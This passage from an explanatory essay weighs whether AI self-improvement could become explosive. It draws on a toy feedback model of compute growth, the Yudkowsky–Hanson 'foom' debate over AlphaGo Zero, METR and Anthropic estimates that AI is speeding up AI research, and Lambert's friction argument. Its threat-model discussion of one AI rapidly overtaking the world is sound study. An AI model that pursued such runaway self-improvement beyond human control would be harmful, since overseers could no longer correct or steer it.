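The third test matters most to the dispute over explosive self-improvement, and these experiments could hardly have passed it. Researchers set the computing budget in advance, so a better score didn't give the system more processors. KataGo even generated experience more slowly as it improved, because the larger networks that played better also took longer to generate games.

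The loops contain some feedback. AlphaGo Zero's improved network guides a stronger search, and STP's improved model writes harder conjectures. The measured curves already include these effects, and most still show diminishing returns. Avoiding diminishing returns would require feedback from outside the loop, such as income from a better model that is spent on more chips, or AI research that makes training more efficient.

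### How feedback can overcome logarithmic returns

A small model shows how strong the feedback has to be. Suppose performance P rises with the logarithm of compute C:

P = k × ln C.

If compute C grows at a constant rate g, ln C rises by g each year and performance P rises by k × g. Performance therefore rises linearly over time, although each equal gain takes more compute than the last.

Now suppose better AI makes compute grow faster, at the rate g = r × P^m. The yearly gain in performance becomes

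k × r × P^m.

The number m measures the strength of the feedback. In the invented example below, a system starts at 100 points and is improving by 50 points a year:

| Growth rate of compute | Start | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (m = 0) | 100 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 300 |
| Rises with the square root of performance (m = 0.5) | 100 | 156 | 189 | 225 | 400 |
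| Rises in proportion to performance (m = 1) | 100 | 165 | 212 | 272 | 739 |
| Rises with the square of performance (m = 2) | 100 | 200 | 400 | infinite | – |

Returns to compute are logarithmic in every row. With any positive feedback, progress accelerates. But it becomes explosive, meaning that performance (P) reaches infinity by a certain date, only if the growth rate of compute rises faster than in proportion to P. Slightly faster isn't always enough, because if the growth rate rises as P × ln P, performance grows extremely fast but is still finite on any given date.

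Explosive growth in the model needs an implausible amount of hardware. If each doubling of compute adds 25 points, going from 100 points to 400 within 18 months takes 12 doublings, or 4,096 times as much compute. Chip factories couldn't expand that quickly, so C would have to mean effective compute, the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Most of the growth in C would then come from better methods, which AI could help to find.

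The model leaves out many things, including the time an experiment takes. The value of m also depends on how we measure performance, so Lewis's objection applies here too. Still, the model shows that a log-linear curve alone can't settle the dispute. We also need to know how fast effective compute grows and how that rate changes as AI improves.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero prompted an exchange on this question between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had earlier debated whether one AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, an event Yudkowsky calls "foom".

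In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for rapid gains. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's position, accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies should matter more than the basic design of an AI system. But a single laboratory built AlphaGo Zero from fairly simple parts, and it played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing all of them. Yudkowsky points out that they did so without redesigning themselves, so progress can be very fast even before self-improvement begins.

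Hanson replied that the dispute was about the whole economy. Computer science already had simple general tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that outperform people at particular tasks, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Hanson expected a system with abilities as broad as the economy's to need complicated combinations of many tools, with the details mattering more than the basic design. Hanson therefore considered AlphaGo Zero little evidence either way, but granted that neither position was easy to refute.

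Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and the real world may contain many facts that a program can't learn that way. But Yudkowsky notes that people needed centuries to learn Go even though they had its complete rules. He suggests treating the claim that those facts are hard to learn quickly as an assumption that later evidence could overturn.

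The improvement curves support parts of both arguments. The two years of progress in Go came largely from changes of method, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. With a fixed method, the daily gains from self-play became much smaller as training went on. Jones looked for sudden jumps in Hex performance that might indicate a key insight, but found that performance rose smoothly with compute. Hex's simple rules may be part of the reason.

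Later systems provide mixed evidence on complexity. The transformer now works for text, code, proofs and Go, so one design has spread much further than Hanson's argument suggests. But the best training methods have many parts. Khatri and colleagues combined eight existing techniques, and AlphaStar needed human games and a league of specialised opponents.

### Training on its own data and doing research

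People designed the better networks that shifted the curves of AlphaGo Zero and KataGo. Language models have begun to do some of this research work. The evidence about it should be treated separately from the evidence about models training on their own output, because a model can do either without the other. For example, a model can write the code for a new training method without training on anything it generated.

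Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its own such work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the research and development, but did none of it fully autonomously.

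To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. As when a model grades its own answers, both copies could make the same mistake. A small improvement in Claude, rather than a sudden leap, could also have produced the jump if many tasks were just short of counting as led by AI in February.

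METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic to see whether the speed of progress had changed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

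The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation is that earlier scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, which would make their recent progress look too fast. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

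The public models' scores alone could also be explained by a single jump from one model, with the same pace of improvement before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons used to double every seven months and have more recently doubled roughly every four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

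A steady doubling time doesn't require feedback, since horizons that follow a power law in compute would grow exponentially whenever compute did. A shorter doubling time could come from faster growth in compute, better training methods or help from AI.

### How much research help it takes to double progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Effective compute grows through both more hardware and better methods. If each had contributed half of that growth and hardware kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast.

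Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore makes a rough guess of ten times as much labour, and notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve times.

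People who expect acceleration can take this calculation to mean that AI has already made researchers about ten times as productive, and that a better model could raise the figure further. Those who expect limits can read it as a clear case of diminishing returns, because a tenfold increase in labour only doubled the rate of progress.

The tenfold figure matches staff reports, but those reports are weak evidence for it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

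The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions mainly because of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is about 80% of the gain from a 1.9-fold speed-up (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%.

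They now expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Part of this forecast doesn't depend on further feedback, because when they projected the recent rate of progress forward without more acceleration, such an AI still arrived by the end of 2027. Progress could therefore be fast enough to produce a superhuman researcher soon without being explosive.

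What happens afterwards depends on the feedback. A simple model by Tom Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain accelerating progress. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their forecast quickly and could not firmly establish why their previous model had been wrong.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI now helps to build AI but doubts that progress will explode. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, he argues that an explosion needs a self-improvement loop that keeps running, produces larger improvements each time and loses no efficiency. He expects enough friction to make progress look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

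Some of the friction arises because AI can take over only narrow tasks. An agent can run experiments to lower a model's error on a test, but a lower error doesn't always make the model more useful to people. A leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and Lambert thinks balancing them takes intuition that agents don't yet have.

Agents working in parallel also bring diminishing returns. Copies of the same model tend to suggest similar ideas, and a researcher who can direct four agents may not be able to think of useful tasks for 400. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

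1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the total speed-up is 5.3. Even if it does that 90% instantly, the total can't exceed 10. People also still decide which projects get a company's limited computing power, and Lambert expects this to remain a smaller source of delay.

Amdahl's law gives a fixed limit only if p, the share of the work that AI can speed up, stays fixed. If AI could speed up 99% of the work, the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times, so Anthropic's automation figures matter to those who expect acceleration. The Next Web also reports an experiment on the kind of judgement that Lambert considers hard to automate. At difficult points in real research, Claude matched human researchers' judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

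METR's results count against a strictly linear forecast, at least for Anthropic's models on that index, because the slope roughly doubled. They don't refute the friction argument. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which Lambert expects AI to handle well, and a single doubling could be a one-time gain from automating the easiest research. To estimate m in the small model, we would need to know how the speed of progress changed over several generations of AI, excluding the effects of extra hardware.

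We would also need to know whether further shifts of the curve get harder to find. In KataGo, the savings in computation after the initial fiftyfold one were much smaller, but a few runs of one program are too few to establish a trend. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.
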